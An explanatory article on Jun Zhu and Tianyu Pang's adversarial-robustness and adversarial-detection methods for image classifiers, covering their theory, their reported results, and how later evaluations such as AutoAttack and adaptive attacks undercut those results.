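# Jun Zhu and Tianyu Pang's robust training objectives and adversarial detection methods

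## Adversarial examples and how defences are tested

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. The classifier is usually a neural network that takes in an image's pixel values and returns a label such as "truck" or "cat". A change too faint for a person to notice can make the network return a wrong label, often with high confidence. Between 2017 and 2022, Tianyu Pang, Jun Zhu and colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing published six methods meant to make classifiers resist such inputs, or at least flag them. How well the methods work depends a great deal on how resistance is measured, and researchers changed how they measured it over the same years.

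Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, classified correctly, and searched for the smallest change that would make it assign a label they chose. Barely visible changes made AlexNet label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". The method succeeded on every sample they tried, and a sizeable share of the altered images also fooled networks with different designs or training data.

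*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that an attacker can replace the search with a single step. Its fast gradient sign method computes whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's loss, then shifts every value by the same tiny amount in the direction that increases it. A shift the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image was enough to make GoogLeNet, another image network, label a panda "gibbon". The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints this example.

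Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the weakness to small changes adding up across many inputs. Suppose one unit in a network adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight of average size m. An attacker who moves every input by ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, raises the sum by εmn. Larger images have more inputs, so the same small ε changes the sum more. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with ε = 8/255 the sum moves by about 96 times the average size of a weight.

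### The classifier and its loss

Pang, Du and Zhu (2018), in *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks*, split a classifier into two parts. The larger part is a stack of layers that turns the image x into a feature vector z, the output of the last hidden layer. The smaller part reads the class off z. It multiplies z by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b, which gives one raw score per class. These scores are the logits:

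a = Wz + b

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

p(i) = exp(a(i)) / Σⱼ exp(a(j))

So the whole classifier is softmax(Wz + b). The standard training loss, softmax cross-entropy, penalises a low probability on the true class y:

L(x, y) = −log p(y) = −a(y) + log Σⱼ exp(a(j))

The loss is about 0.1 when a network gives the true class a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 when the probability is 0.01. Pang and colleagues observed that researchers had put great effort into the layers that produce z and little into the step after them. Most of the six methods change the end of the network or the loss.

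### Budgets, PGD and adversarial training

A robustness claim needs to specify what the attacker may do. For small colour images, the usual perturbation budget is ε = 8/255, which lets the attacker change each pixel value by at most 8 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. (Pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, and some papers round the budget to 0.031.) In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues concede that this kind of limit matches real attackers poorly, but they argue for using it because a model that fails under it will almost certainly also fail under more realistic conditions.

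The workhorse attack within such a budget is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats the one-step attack many times with smaller steps. One step is

xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

Here ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, α is the step size, and Proj brings any pixel value that differs from the original by more than ε back within that limit. With α = 2/255, a pixel that starts at 0.500 reaches 0.531, the limit set by ε, after four steps in the same direction. The projection then keeps it there while other pixels continue to change. PGD-20 takes 20 steps.

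Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the attack into a training method. They looked for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average, over images, of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximisation by finding the change δ that increases the loss most, and the defender solves the outer minimisation by choosing weights that reduce that loss. In practice, adversarial training alternates between the two, running PGD against the current weights and then updating the weights on the images PGD produced. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, their best network kept 46% accuracy under attack.

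They also had a reason to think PGD was a fair test. For several images, they restarted it from 100,000 random points within the budget, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture has held up well for networks trained their way, but it doesn't cover networks whose gradients contain no useful information, and many later defences produced such networks.

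### Why a failed attack proves little

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. In an oblivious attack, the attacker does not know that a defence is present. In a white-box attack, the attacker fully knows the model and its defence. An adaptive attack is a white-box attack designed for the defence under test.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) evaded all ten of the detection schemes they studied. One scheme, which trains the network with an additional class for adversarial inputs, caught 98.5% of oblivious attacks (those made without knowledge of the defence) on handwritten digits. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack algorithm directly on the defended network, it succeeded every time, and the changes to the images were only about 10% larger than those needed without the defence. Carlini and colleagues therefore call resistance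 to an oblivious attacker a bare minimum. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which is to assume that the enemy knows the system.

A white-box attack such as PGD can miss adversarial examples that exist if the defence makes gradients uninformative, because the attack then moves in unhelpful directions or not at all. This effect is called gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 whose white-box robustness had been claimed without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly.

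One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, an operation with no useful derivative. Combined with adversarial training, it appeared to keep 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. Athalye and colleagues used the actual encoding to compute the network's output but a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient, and accuracy fell to 30%. Ordinary adversarial training, which they could not break, kept 47% accuracy in the same study. Adding the encoding had therefore made the network less robust, because the attack used in training was too weak to improve its robustness much.

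They also listed symptoms of masking that a reader can look for in a paper's own results:

- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks without access to the model do better than white-box attacks.
- Random guessing within the budget finds adversarial examples that PGD misses.
- A larger budget does not help the attacker, or even an unlimited one leaves some accuracy standing.

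Masking does not require an exotic operation. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the image is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits:

∇ₓL = (p(y) − 1) ∇ₓa(y) + Σ over i ≠ y of p(i) ∇ₓa(i)

If the network is nearly certain of the right class, p(y) is close to 1 and every other p(i) is close to 0. All the terms in the gradient then shrink towards zero, and the computer may round them to exactly zero. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 1,000 doesn't change its decision on any image, so its adversarial examples stay the same, but the gradient PGD uses may become zero, in which case PGD never moves. Croce and Hein (2020) demonstrated this on a published defence in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. At the original scale, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD achieved little. PGD worked once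 they divided the logits by a constant.

Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value. It is the share of images for which the attacks tried so far have found no adversarial example, and a better attack can only lower it. Computing the true value is intractable for networks of any useful size.

### Thirteen defences and two standard tests

By 2020 authors had taken much of this advice, and most published new defences with adaptive attacks they had designed themselves. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether those attacks were adequate. They chose thirteen defences accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and reported on all thirteen whatever the outcome. For each defence they read the paper and the code, wrote down guesses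 about where the original evaluation might have gone wrong, and built the simplest attack that would test each guess, usually plain gradient descent on a better-chosen loss.

Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences, using only techniques already in the literature. Most of the defences added nothing over an undefended baseline. The defences' authors had applied the existing attack techniques poorly in their own tests. A common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence without refitting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues say only that nobody had yet shown the underlying ideas worked, not that the ideas are worthless. They sent their results to the defences' authors, who acknowledged the attacks in every case but one, where they did not reply.

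Pang is the first author of three of the thirteen defences. Two are among the six methods: the Max-Mahalanobis center loss, whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 0.5%, and mixup inference, whose accuracy ended up close to that of the same model without it. The third is a 2019 method for training diverse ensembles of networks. The center-loss paper was one of the few in the group with no adaptive test.

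Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, but in the same year Croce and Hein automated as much as they could. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts a defence as having failed on an image if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. They start with large steps, and when progress stalls, they halve the step and return to the best point so far. One uses cross-entropy. The other uses a loss that divides the gap between the true class's logit and the largest other logit by the gap between the first and third largest logits, so multiplying all the logits by 1,000 doesn't change the loss. The other two attacks are FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients and so offers some protection against gradient masking.

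On 48 of 49 deterministic models from recent papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network fell only 3 points, from 47% to 44%. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, but do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

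RobustBench (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard built on that test. Its maintainers rerun AutoAttack on each submitted model, at ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and also list a lower robust accuracy when someone finds a stronger attack. They exclude models with zero gradients, models that run an optimisation loop at inference, and models with randomised outputs, because a fixed set of attacks tends to overestimate their robustness. The last rule excludes mixup inference, which draws images at random. *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness.

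### Zhu, Pang and the six papers

Zhu is a professor of computer science at Tsinghua, and Pang took his doctorate there under him. By the last of the six papers, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang had a second affiliation, with Sea AI Lab in Singapore. Pang is first author and Zhu a co-author throughout. In order of appearance, the methods are:

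- Reverse cross-entropy (first version 2017, NeurIPS 2018), with Chao Du and Yinpeng Dong. It changes the training loss, and a detector then rejects inputs whose features look unusual.
- Max-Mahalanobis networks (ICML 2018), with Du. They replace the learned final layer, W and b, with one computed from fixed and evenly spaced class centres.
- The Max-Mahalanobis center loss (ICLR 2020), with Kun Xu, Dong, Du and Ning Chen. It keeps the fixed centres but drops softmax cross-entropy, and trains the features to lie close to the centre of their class.
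- Mixup inference (ICLR 2020), with Xu. It leaves the trained weights as they are and changes how predictions are read out, averaging the logits over blends of the input with other images.
- Hypersphere embedding (NeurIPS 2020), with Xiao Yang, Dong, Xu and Hang Su. It rescales both the features and the final layer's weights to fixed length during adversarial training, so that only the angles between them count.
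- The self-consistent robust error, or SCORE (ICML 2022), with Min Lin, Yang and Shuicheng Yan. It redefines the quantity that adversarial training minimises.

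## Fixed class centres in feature space

The Max-Mahalanobis network of 2018 and the center loss of 2020 use the same fixed class centres. Both are meant to keep the classes far apart in feature space, where each image is a point given by its feature vector z.

### Why the centres form a simplex

The argument starts from idealised data. Each class is a Gaussian cloud whose points scatter around a centre μ with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction (an identity covariance matrix), and all classes are equally common. For such data the best classifier is linear discriminant analysis, a method from classical statistics that in this case assigns each point to the nearest centre. The boundary between two classes is then the flat surface halfway between their centres, and the cheapest attack moves a point straight to that surface. Pang and colleagues showed that if the centres are a distance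 Δ apart, the expected length of the move is

E[d] = √(2/π) · exp(−Δ²/8) + (Δ/2) · [1 − 2Φ(−Δ/2)]

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The expected distance grows with Δ. It is 0.80 when the centres coincide, only because the points scatter. Once Δ exceeds 10, it is almost exactly Δ/2.

An attacker can pick the closest pair of classes, so the authors measured a classifier's robustness by its smallest Δ/2. Longer centre vectors would increase this without limit. They therefore capped the squared length of every centre at C and put the average of the centres at the origin. With L classes, the smallest Δ/2 can then be at most

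√( LC / (2(L − 1)) )

The proof is short. The smallest squared distance between centres cannot exceed the average one, and the average over all pairs is at most 2LC/(L − 1). The bound holds with equality only if every centre has full length and every pair is equally far apart, which amounts to a condition on inner products:

μᵢ · μⱼ = C if i = j, and −C/(L − 1) if i ≠ j

Centres that satisfy this condition are the corners of a regular simplex. Three centres form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron. L centres need a feature vector with at least L − 1 dimensions. Pang and colleagues call the mixture of Gaussians with these centres the Max-Mahalanobis distribution, after the Mahalanobis distance, which measures length in units of a distribution's spread.

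For CIFAR-10 they used L = 10 and C = 100, so each centre lies 10 units from the origin. The inner product of two different centres is −100/9, or −11.1. Their squared distance is 100 + 100 + 22.2 = 222.2, which makes the distance 14.9 and the bound 7.45. A typical point would have to move more than seven standard deviations to reach another class.

### Training towards the centres

Images are nothing like Gaussian clouds in pixel space, so the network has to learn features that are. A short algorithm computes the ten centres before training. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of class k as the density of cloud k at z, divided by the sum of all ten densities. Because the centres have equal length, most terms cancel, leaving

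p(k) = exp(μₖ · z) / Σⱼ exp(μⱼ · z)

This is an ordinary softmax classifier with the centres as its weight matrix W and a bias b of zero. Training minimises the usual cross-entropy and adjusts only the layers that produce z. C was chosen by cross-validation, because a small C makes the classes overlap and a large one encourages overfitting.

They tested the idea on ResNet-32, a standard image network with 32 layers. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the Max-Mahalanobis network had an error rate of 8.04%, compared with 7.13% for the network with a normal softmax layer. They also attacked both networks with the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD, at ε = 0.04 (about 10/255). The softmax network's accuracy fell to 5.5%, while the Max-Mahalanobis network's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, to 91.2%.

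Other numbers in the same paper give reason for suspicion. Accuracy under the iterative attack was still 89.7% at ε = 0.20, five times the budget and well past the point where the authors expect people to notice the change. Yet the C&W attack, which searches for the smallest change that works, succeeded on nearly every image. Its average root-mean-square distortion was 2.80 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, compared with 0.67 for softmax, but ε = 0.04 lets the attacker move every pixel value by about 10. Adversarial examples were therefore probably plentiful within the budget, and the iterative attack was failing to find them.

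When a feature vector sits exactly on its class centre, the logit for the correct class is 100 and the others are −11.1. Each wrong class then has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁸, small enough to round to zero, which may cause gradient masking.

### The gap between features and pixels

The theory also has a gap, because the bound of 7.45 is a distance between feature vectors, while the attacker's budget applies to pixels. Connecting the two requires a limit on how far the features can move when the pixels change slightly. Pang and colleagues say that robustness in feature space leads to robustness in the input space, but they do not prove such a limit, and their training loss does not enforce one.

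The margin guarantees little. A change of 8/255 to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of 1.74. If the network stretches that change by a factor of 4.3 towards the boundary, a feature vector at its class centre reaches the boundary. Multiplying both the centres and the network's features by 10 also raises the bound on the margin to 74.5 without changing any predictions.

Researchers still use Gaussian mixture models for robust classification. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) constructs a classifier that is provably robust to attacks of bounded Euclidean length when the data follow a Gaussian mixture. The classifier assigns each point to the nearest ellipsoid by Mahalanobis distance, so each class can have its own shape. This type of proof covers changes to the classifier's input vector. If a neural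 network produces that vector, covering changes to the pixels also requires a bound on how much the network's output can change.

### The center loss and the case against softmax

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, addressed a different weakness of the 2018 method. Softmax cross-entropy depends only on the differences between logits. Moving a feature vector farther from the boundary can always lower its loss, and nothing draws it towards other members of its class. The Max-Mahalanobis network has fixed centres but trains with the same kind of loss, which does little to gather features around them.

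The center loss supplies that reason. For an image of class y it is

L = ½ ‖z − μ*_y‖²

where μ*_y is the simplex corner assigned to the class. The loss reaches zero only at the centre itself. At test time the network picks the class whose centre is nearest. An older center loss, which Wen and colleagues proposed in 2016, lets the centres move during training and has to run alongside softmax, because otherwise all features and centres shrink to zero. Fixed centres rule out that collapse.

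The authors made their case in terms of sample density, the number of training points in a small region of feature space divided by the region's volume. Under the center loss, all points with loss c lie on a sphere of radius √(2c) around their centre. In d dimensions, the paper gives the density there as proportional to

Nₖ · pₖ(c) / c^((d−1)/2)

Here Nₖ is the number of training images in class k, and pₖ(c) describes how common the loss value c is among them. As training pushes c towards zero, the denominator shrinks rapidly, so the density rises steeply. Pang, Zhu and their colleagues derived the opposite behaviour for softmax losses in which each class has its own spread. As the loss falls, points lie on larger spheres and become sparser, although batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network, stops them from drifting off to infinity. Softmax also divides the data more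 finely, since each region contains only images of one class that share the same highest-scoring wrong class. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, so there are on average fewer than two images per pair of classes under softmax, compared with about 1,300 per class under the center loss.

Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues showed in 2018 that learning a robust classifier can take far more data than learning an accurate one, and suggested that data sets such as CIFAR-10 may be too small. In response, other groups added unlabelled images. Pang and colleagues, also motivated by this result, hoped to get more out of the existing images by packing their features densely, so that each point would have enough neighbours to learn from.

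This step of the argument is a doubtful intuition. The shortage that Schmidt and colleagues described concerns images. Moving the features of 5,000 truck photographs to a single point makes the density there very high but provides no information about slightly altered trucks. A network could map every training image exactly onto its class centre and still classify an adversarial neighbour of each image incorrectly.

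### What the authors measured

The experiments were more careful than those of 2018. Attacks on networks trained with the center loss used that loss in place of cross-entropy. The table gives Pang and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-32 at ε = 8/255, as percentages of test images classified correctly. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a label chosen in advance. The adversarially trained networks in the table were trained on targeted attacks.

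| Training method | Clean | Untargeted PGD-50 | Targeted PGD-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 92.9 | 3.6 | 1 or less |
| Max-Mahalanobis network (2018) | 92.4 | 9.7 | 1 or less |
| Center loss, random centres | 92.3 | 18.4 | 20.9 |
| Center loss, simplex centres | 92.7 | 24.8 | 26.6 |
| Adversarial training, softmax | 83.7 | 47.8 | 69.8 |
| Adversarial training, center loss | 83.0 | 53.5 | 67.0 |

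The second row shows Zhu and Pang's retest of their earlier method. Accuracy under attack fell from 91.2% in 2018 to 9.7%, at a slightly smaller budget. Even 9.7% overstates the method's robustness, because an image that a targeted attack pushes into a wrong class also counts as a success for an untargeted attacker. True robust accuracy was therefore at most 1%.

The third row replaces the simplex with centres drawn at random from a sphere of the same radius. This version still did better than the 2018 network, which has the best possible spacing but no pull towards the centres. Going from random centres to the simplex added 6.4 points under the untargeted attack. By these measurements, pulling features towards the centres mattered more than the optimal spacing that both methods are named after.

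To rule out gradient masking, the authors also ran SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient by querying the network at many randomly altered inputs. Accuracy was 57% with 128 queries per estimate, 41% with 4,096 and 37% with 8,192. The last figure is close to the 36% that remained after ten steps of ordinary PGD, which they took as a sign that the robustness was genuine. But both attacks optimised the same loss, so the match suggests that PGD was optimising that loss properly and leaves open whether an attacker should be maximising it.

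The center loss also improved accuracy on images that were randomly altered rather than attacked. With random noise added, accuracy was 69.3% for the center loss and 52.0% for softmax. With random rotations, it was 87.2% and 83.5%, respectively. Later work on worst-case attacks does not contradict these gains, because they were measured on average-case disturbances.

### The stronger tests

Tramèr and colleagues chose the center loss to represent defences that replace softmax cross-entropy, and expected it to be a strong candidate because it strengthened the 2018 method. They found that the logits, which here are negative distances to the centres, were very unlike those of a normal classifier, with the largest near 0 and the rest near −200. This roughly matches the geometry of the simplex, where a point on its own centre has a squared distance of 222 to every other centre. Gaps this large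 mask the gradient of cross-entropy, and rescaling the logits lowered accuracy from 24% to 18%. An attack loss that matched how the network makes its decisions lowered accuracy to below 0.5% at ε = 0.031.

Tramèr and colleagues found no adaptive test in the center-loss paper, but the conference version contains one, though it missed a lot. In the untargeted PGD runs, Pang and colleagues had the attack push features away from the correct centre, but a feature vector can move a long way from its centre, for instance straight outward from the origin, and still be closer to it than to any other. In their appendix, they name a different objective as the best for producing a wrong label, but they used it only with the C&W attack.

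AutoAttack led to the same result without being tailored to the defence. Croce and Hein ran it on a 110-layer network trained with the center loss, and robust accuracy fell to zero, compared with the 31.4% originally reported. When they used only the part of AutoAttack that maximises cross-entropy, robust accuracy was 89.48%, barely below the clean accuracy of 93.52%, so that attack alone would have made the defence look close to perfect.

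The official code page for the two methods, *Max Mahalanobis Training*, describes them as producing more robust models without reducing clean accuracy. It includes no response to either evaluation.

### With adversarial training

Adversarial training supplies what the fixed centres lack, because it shows the network how small pixel changes move its features. Pang and colleagues pointed out that the two fit together neatly. Suppose the loss pulls an image x and its adversarial version x′ towards the same centre μ. Then

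½ ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖² ≤ ‖z(x) − μ‖² + ‖z(x′) − μ‖²

so a low loss on both images also keeps their features close to each other. The limit applies only to the adversarial examples that training happens to find.

In the paper's tests, the combination reached 53.5% accuracy under untargeted PGD-50, against 47.8% for adversarial training with softmax. Training on untargeted attacks instead shrank the lead to 55.0% against 53.9%. Doubling the perturbation budget to ε = 16/255 cut the softmax network's accuracy from 47.8% to 16.0%, but the center-loss network's only from 53.5% to 45.1%. Such a small drop looks odd and is a common symptom of gradient masking.

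Croce and Hein tested an adversarially trained version with a reported robust accuracy of 55.0%, which AutoAttack reduced to 43.48%. The overestimate of 11.5 points is larger than either of the leads over softmax. Mądry and colleagues' network scored slightly higher, at 44.04%, though it is much bigger. Croce and Hein did not test a ResNet-32 adversarially trained with softmax, so their results do not show whether the center loss helped, but the published evidence that it did is now weak.

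In April 2026 this model ranked 81st of 99 entries on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list. The top model had 73.71% robust accuracy, and its training set included 300 million additional synthetic images. Adding these images fits Schmidt and colleagues' diagnosis that robust learning needs more data.

### Simplex geometry since then

A regular simplex places all class centres equally far apart, even though cats resemble dogs more than trucks. Even in the 2018 network, the features for cats and dogs ended up close together. Pang and colleagues expected the problem to be worse with many classes. They suggested letting the centres shift slightly during training or arranging them in a tree of related classes, but tested neither idea.

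Recent work adds the simplex to adversarial training. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) deals with data in which a few classes have most of the images. It proves a sufficient condition for robustness that depends on the smallest angle between the weight vectors of any two classes. The simplex, which this literature calls an equiangular tight frame, makes that angle as large as possible, about 96 degrees for ten classes. Training still runs a form of PGD within the usual pixel budget, with an extra term that keeps the altered images' features near those typical of their class.

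*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) compares classifiers that pick the nearest class centroid with those that use a learned linear layer, and finds that changing the decision rule alone can alter robustness substantially. The Tsinghua experiments had not isolated this factor, because the center loss changed the decision rule and the training loss at once. In practice, nearest-centroid classifiers generally fall behind learned layers as data sets and the number of classes grow.

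## Detecting adversarial inputs and averaging over mixed images

Zhu and Pang introduced fixed class centres to help a network label altered images correctly. Pang, Du and colleagues (2017) had earlier pursued an easier goal in *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, which was to detect altered images and refuse to label them. A partly automated car, for instance, could hand control to a person whenever its classifier refuses. The 2017 method combines a new training loss, reverse cross-entropy, with a detector that another group had proposed.

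### Reverse cross-entropy

Ordinary cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class. If a network gives a truck a probability of 0.99, its loss is the same whether the remaining 0.01 all goes to "automobile" or spreads evenly over the nine wrong classes. Reverse cross-entropy makes the spread matter. For an image of class y, the target is a probability of 0 for y and 1/(L−1) for each of the other classes:

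L_R(x, y) = −(1/(L−1)) · Σ over i ≠ y of log p(i)

Training on this loss produces a classifier that ranks the true class last. Negating all the logits before the softmax then gives ordinary predictions.

With three classes, the trained network might output the probabilities (0.002, 0.499, 0.499) for an image of the first class. Negating the logits is equivalent to replacing each probability with its reciprocal and rescaling so that they sum to 1. The reciprocals are 500, 2.004 and 2.004, and dividing by their sum gives about (0.992, 0.004, 0.004).

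Label smoothing, an older technique, also evens out the probabilities of the wrong classes. For example, it might set a target of 0.9 for the true class and divide the remaining 0.1 equally among the others, but a perfectly trained network then assigns the true class a probability of 0.9 instead of 1. Reverse cross-entropy doesn't have this bias. Pang and colleagues proved that if the reversed probabilities are within a small α of their targets, then with L classes the final probabilities are within α(L−1)² of the correct answer, and those of any two wrong classes differ by at most 2α²(L−1)². With ten classes and α = 0.001, these bounds are 0.081 and 0.00016. Under ordinary cross-entropy or label smoothing, the bound on the difference between two wrong classes shrinks only in proportion to α.

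Equal scores for the wrong classes help detection because they put normal images in or near a thin region of feature space. Two classes have equal logits only on a flat surface in that space. With three classes and two-dimensional features, the points where both wrong classes tie form a line. With ten classes, nine wrong logits have to tie, which imposes eight conditions, so the region has eight fewer dimensions than the feature space. An attacker who has to keep the wrong classes tied can only move along this region. Where it meets the edge of the class, all ten logits are equal and the network's confidence is just 10%, which is easy to flag.

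However, an attacker can try to push a feature vector past the edge and into another class's thin region, where it would look like a normal member of that class. The defence works only if small pixel changes rarely move a feature vector into such a region. Pang and Zhu tested this condition but did not prove it, as with the margin between fixed centres.

### The kernel-density detector

Reuben Feinman and colleagues proposed the detector in 2017. It measures how crowded the feature space is around an input, counting only training images of the class that the network predicts. If those n images have feature vectors zᵢ, the density is

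K(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ exp(−‖z − zᵢ‖² / σ²)

The system returns the predicted label if K(x) exceeds a threshold and "not sure" otherwise. The bandwidth σ determines how near a training image must be to add much to the sum. Pang and colleagues set σ² to about 3.85 for networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy and 0.385 for those trained with the reverse loss. A training image one unit away therefore adds 0.77 to the sum with ordinary cross-entropy, but only 0.07 with the reverse loss.

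With the new loss, ResNet-32's error rate on clean CIFAR-10 images was 7.02%, slightly lower than with ordinary training. The authors measured detection by AUC, the chance that a random normal image scores higher than a random adversarial one. AUC is given here on a scale of 0 to 100, where guessing gives 50.

On CIFAR-10, the reverse loss helped most against the oblivious attack that was hardest to detect, a high-confidence version of C&W that makes the network more than 99% sure of the wrong label. The density detector's AUC against this attack was 91.8 with the reverse loss and 75.4 with ordinary training. Detection by confidence alone failed, with an AUC of 0.2 even on the reverse-trained network, because nearly every adversarial image got a higher confidence than the normal ones. Against the one-step fast gradient sign method, the reverse loss did slightly worse than ordinary training,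 with an AUC of 98.0 compared with 99.7.

### How visible is the noise?

The white-box test used an attack that Carlini and Wagner had built against this detector. It searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label and also gives the image a higher density than half of the training images. On ordinary networks, nearly every CIFAR-10 example met the density target. On reverse-trained networks, 12% failed to meet it. Any threshold that caught the other 88% would also reject at least half of the training images.

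The better evidence for the method is the increase in average root-mean-square distortion, from 1.26 to 3.89 on the 0-to-255 scale. Pang and colleagues say that the resulting images have "macroscopic noises" that a person could easily filter out, and that the images are not strictly adversarial examples.

This claim is hard to accept for CIFAR-10. Multiplying 3.89 by the square root of 3,072 and dividing by 255 gives a Euclidean length of about 0.85 on the 0-to-1 scale. That is about half the 1.74 allowed by the usual budget of 8/255, and researchers routinely treat images altered by the full budget as valid adversarial examples. The noise could still stand out if the attack concentrates it in a few places, and 0.85 exceeds 0.5, a common limit for attacks measured by Euclidean length. The claim is more plausible for handwritten digits, where the mean distortion of 31.59 corresponds to a length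 of 3.47. Carlini and Wagner judged that people begin to notice changes to digits at around 3.81.

The authors also tried a version of the attack that aims for both high confidence and high density. No example reached the density target, and they concluded that fooling both measures at once is difficult. But no example reached it on ordinary networks either, so the attack may simply have been a poor one.

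### What the ten broken detectors had in common

Carlini and Wagner evaded ten detectors in 2017, including the kernel-density detector. Five of the ten added no robustness against a white-box attacker, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data. The study found that properties thought to distinguish adversarial examples often came from the data set or from a weak attack. One detector used principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which images vary, and picked up a clear difference between normal and altered digits. The difference was in the border pixels, which are nearly always black in the original digits and slightly brighter after an attack. It disappeared on CIFAR-10. Another detector, a neural network that took the classifier's inner layers as input, caught 99% of simple attacks. It caught 81% of C&W attacks, while also rejecting 28% of normal images.

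Carlini and Wagner found that 80% of the adversarial images on CIFAR-10 had a higher kernel density than the originals they came from, and concluded that the kernel density detector cannot work on that data set. Yet Pang and colleagues used the detector with ordinary training as their strong baseline and reported an AUC of 95.3 for it against the standard C&W attack. These results could both be correct, because the groups trained their networks separately and the score depends on σ. But the baseline is evidently fragile, which makes an improvement over it harder to interpret.

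Reverse cross-entropy was not among the ten detectors, nor among the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues retested in 2020. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) restates the original results without adding a new test. The evidence for the method's white-box robustness therefore comes mainly from its authors' own attacks.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

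Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a limit on how much easier detection can be than classification, even though a detector only has to notice that something is wrong. He called a detector robust on an image x if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within a distance ε. He then constructed, from any such detector, a classifier that never rejects and is robust within ε/2.

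The construction first runs the detector on a possibly altered image x′. If the detector returns a label, the construction uses it. If the detector rejects x′, the construction searches the images within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label.

To see why this works, suppose x′ lies within ε/2 of the original x. The search always finds an image, because x itself is within ε/2 of x′ and the detector accepts it. Any other image the search finds is at most ε/2 from x′, and so at most ε from x. The detector is robust out to ε, so it correctly labels every image it accepts in that range. The same reasoning explains why an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

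Searching every nearby image is far too slow to be practical, so the theorem doesn't rule out a good detector. Tramèr argues that it should still make readers suspicious of surprisingly good detection results. The construction needs no additional training data, and a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does, so a surprisingly good detector implies an equally surprising classifier.

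He applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the results for 12 of them implied classifiers much more robust than the best then known. Feinman and colleagues' results for kernel density on CIFAR-10 implied at least 43% robust accuracy at a Euclidean distance of 1.35, where the best classifier reached 36%. Another detector's results implied 75%, where the best classifier reached 30%. Most of the papers reported only tests against fixed attacks. The 14 detectors do not include reverse cross-entropy, and its main reported measure, AUC, is not enough to calculate the robust accuracy it would imply.

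Detection still has some value because of the factor of two. Among defences with mathematical guarantees, one classifier achieved 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 4/255, and one detector achieved 37% at 8/255. The option to reject inputs let the detector withstand about twice the perturbation budget at a similar accuracy, as the theorem would predict.

### Two measures of confidence

Pang and Zhu returned to rejection in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), this time trying to reject misclassified images, whatever the cause of the error. They began with adversarially trained networks, which correctly label more than half of the adversarial images on CIFAR-10, so rejecting every adversarial image would discard correct answers.

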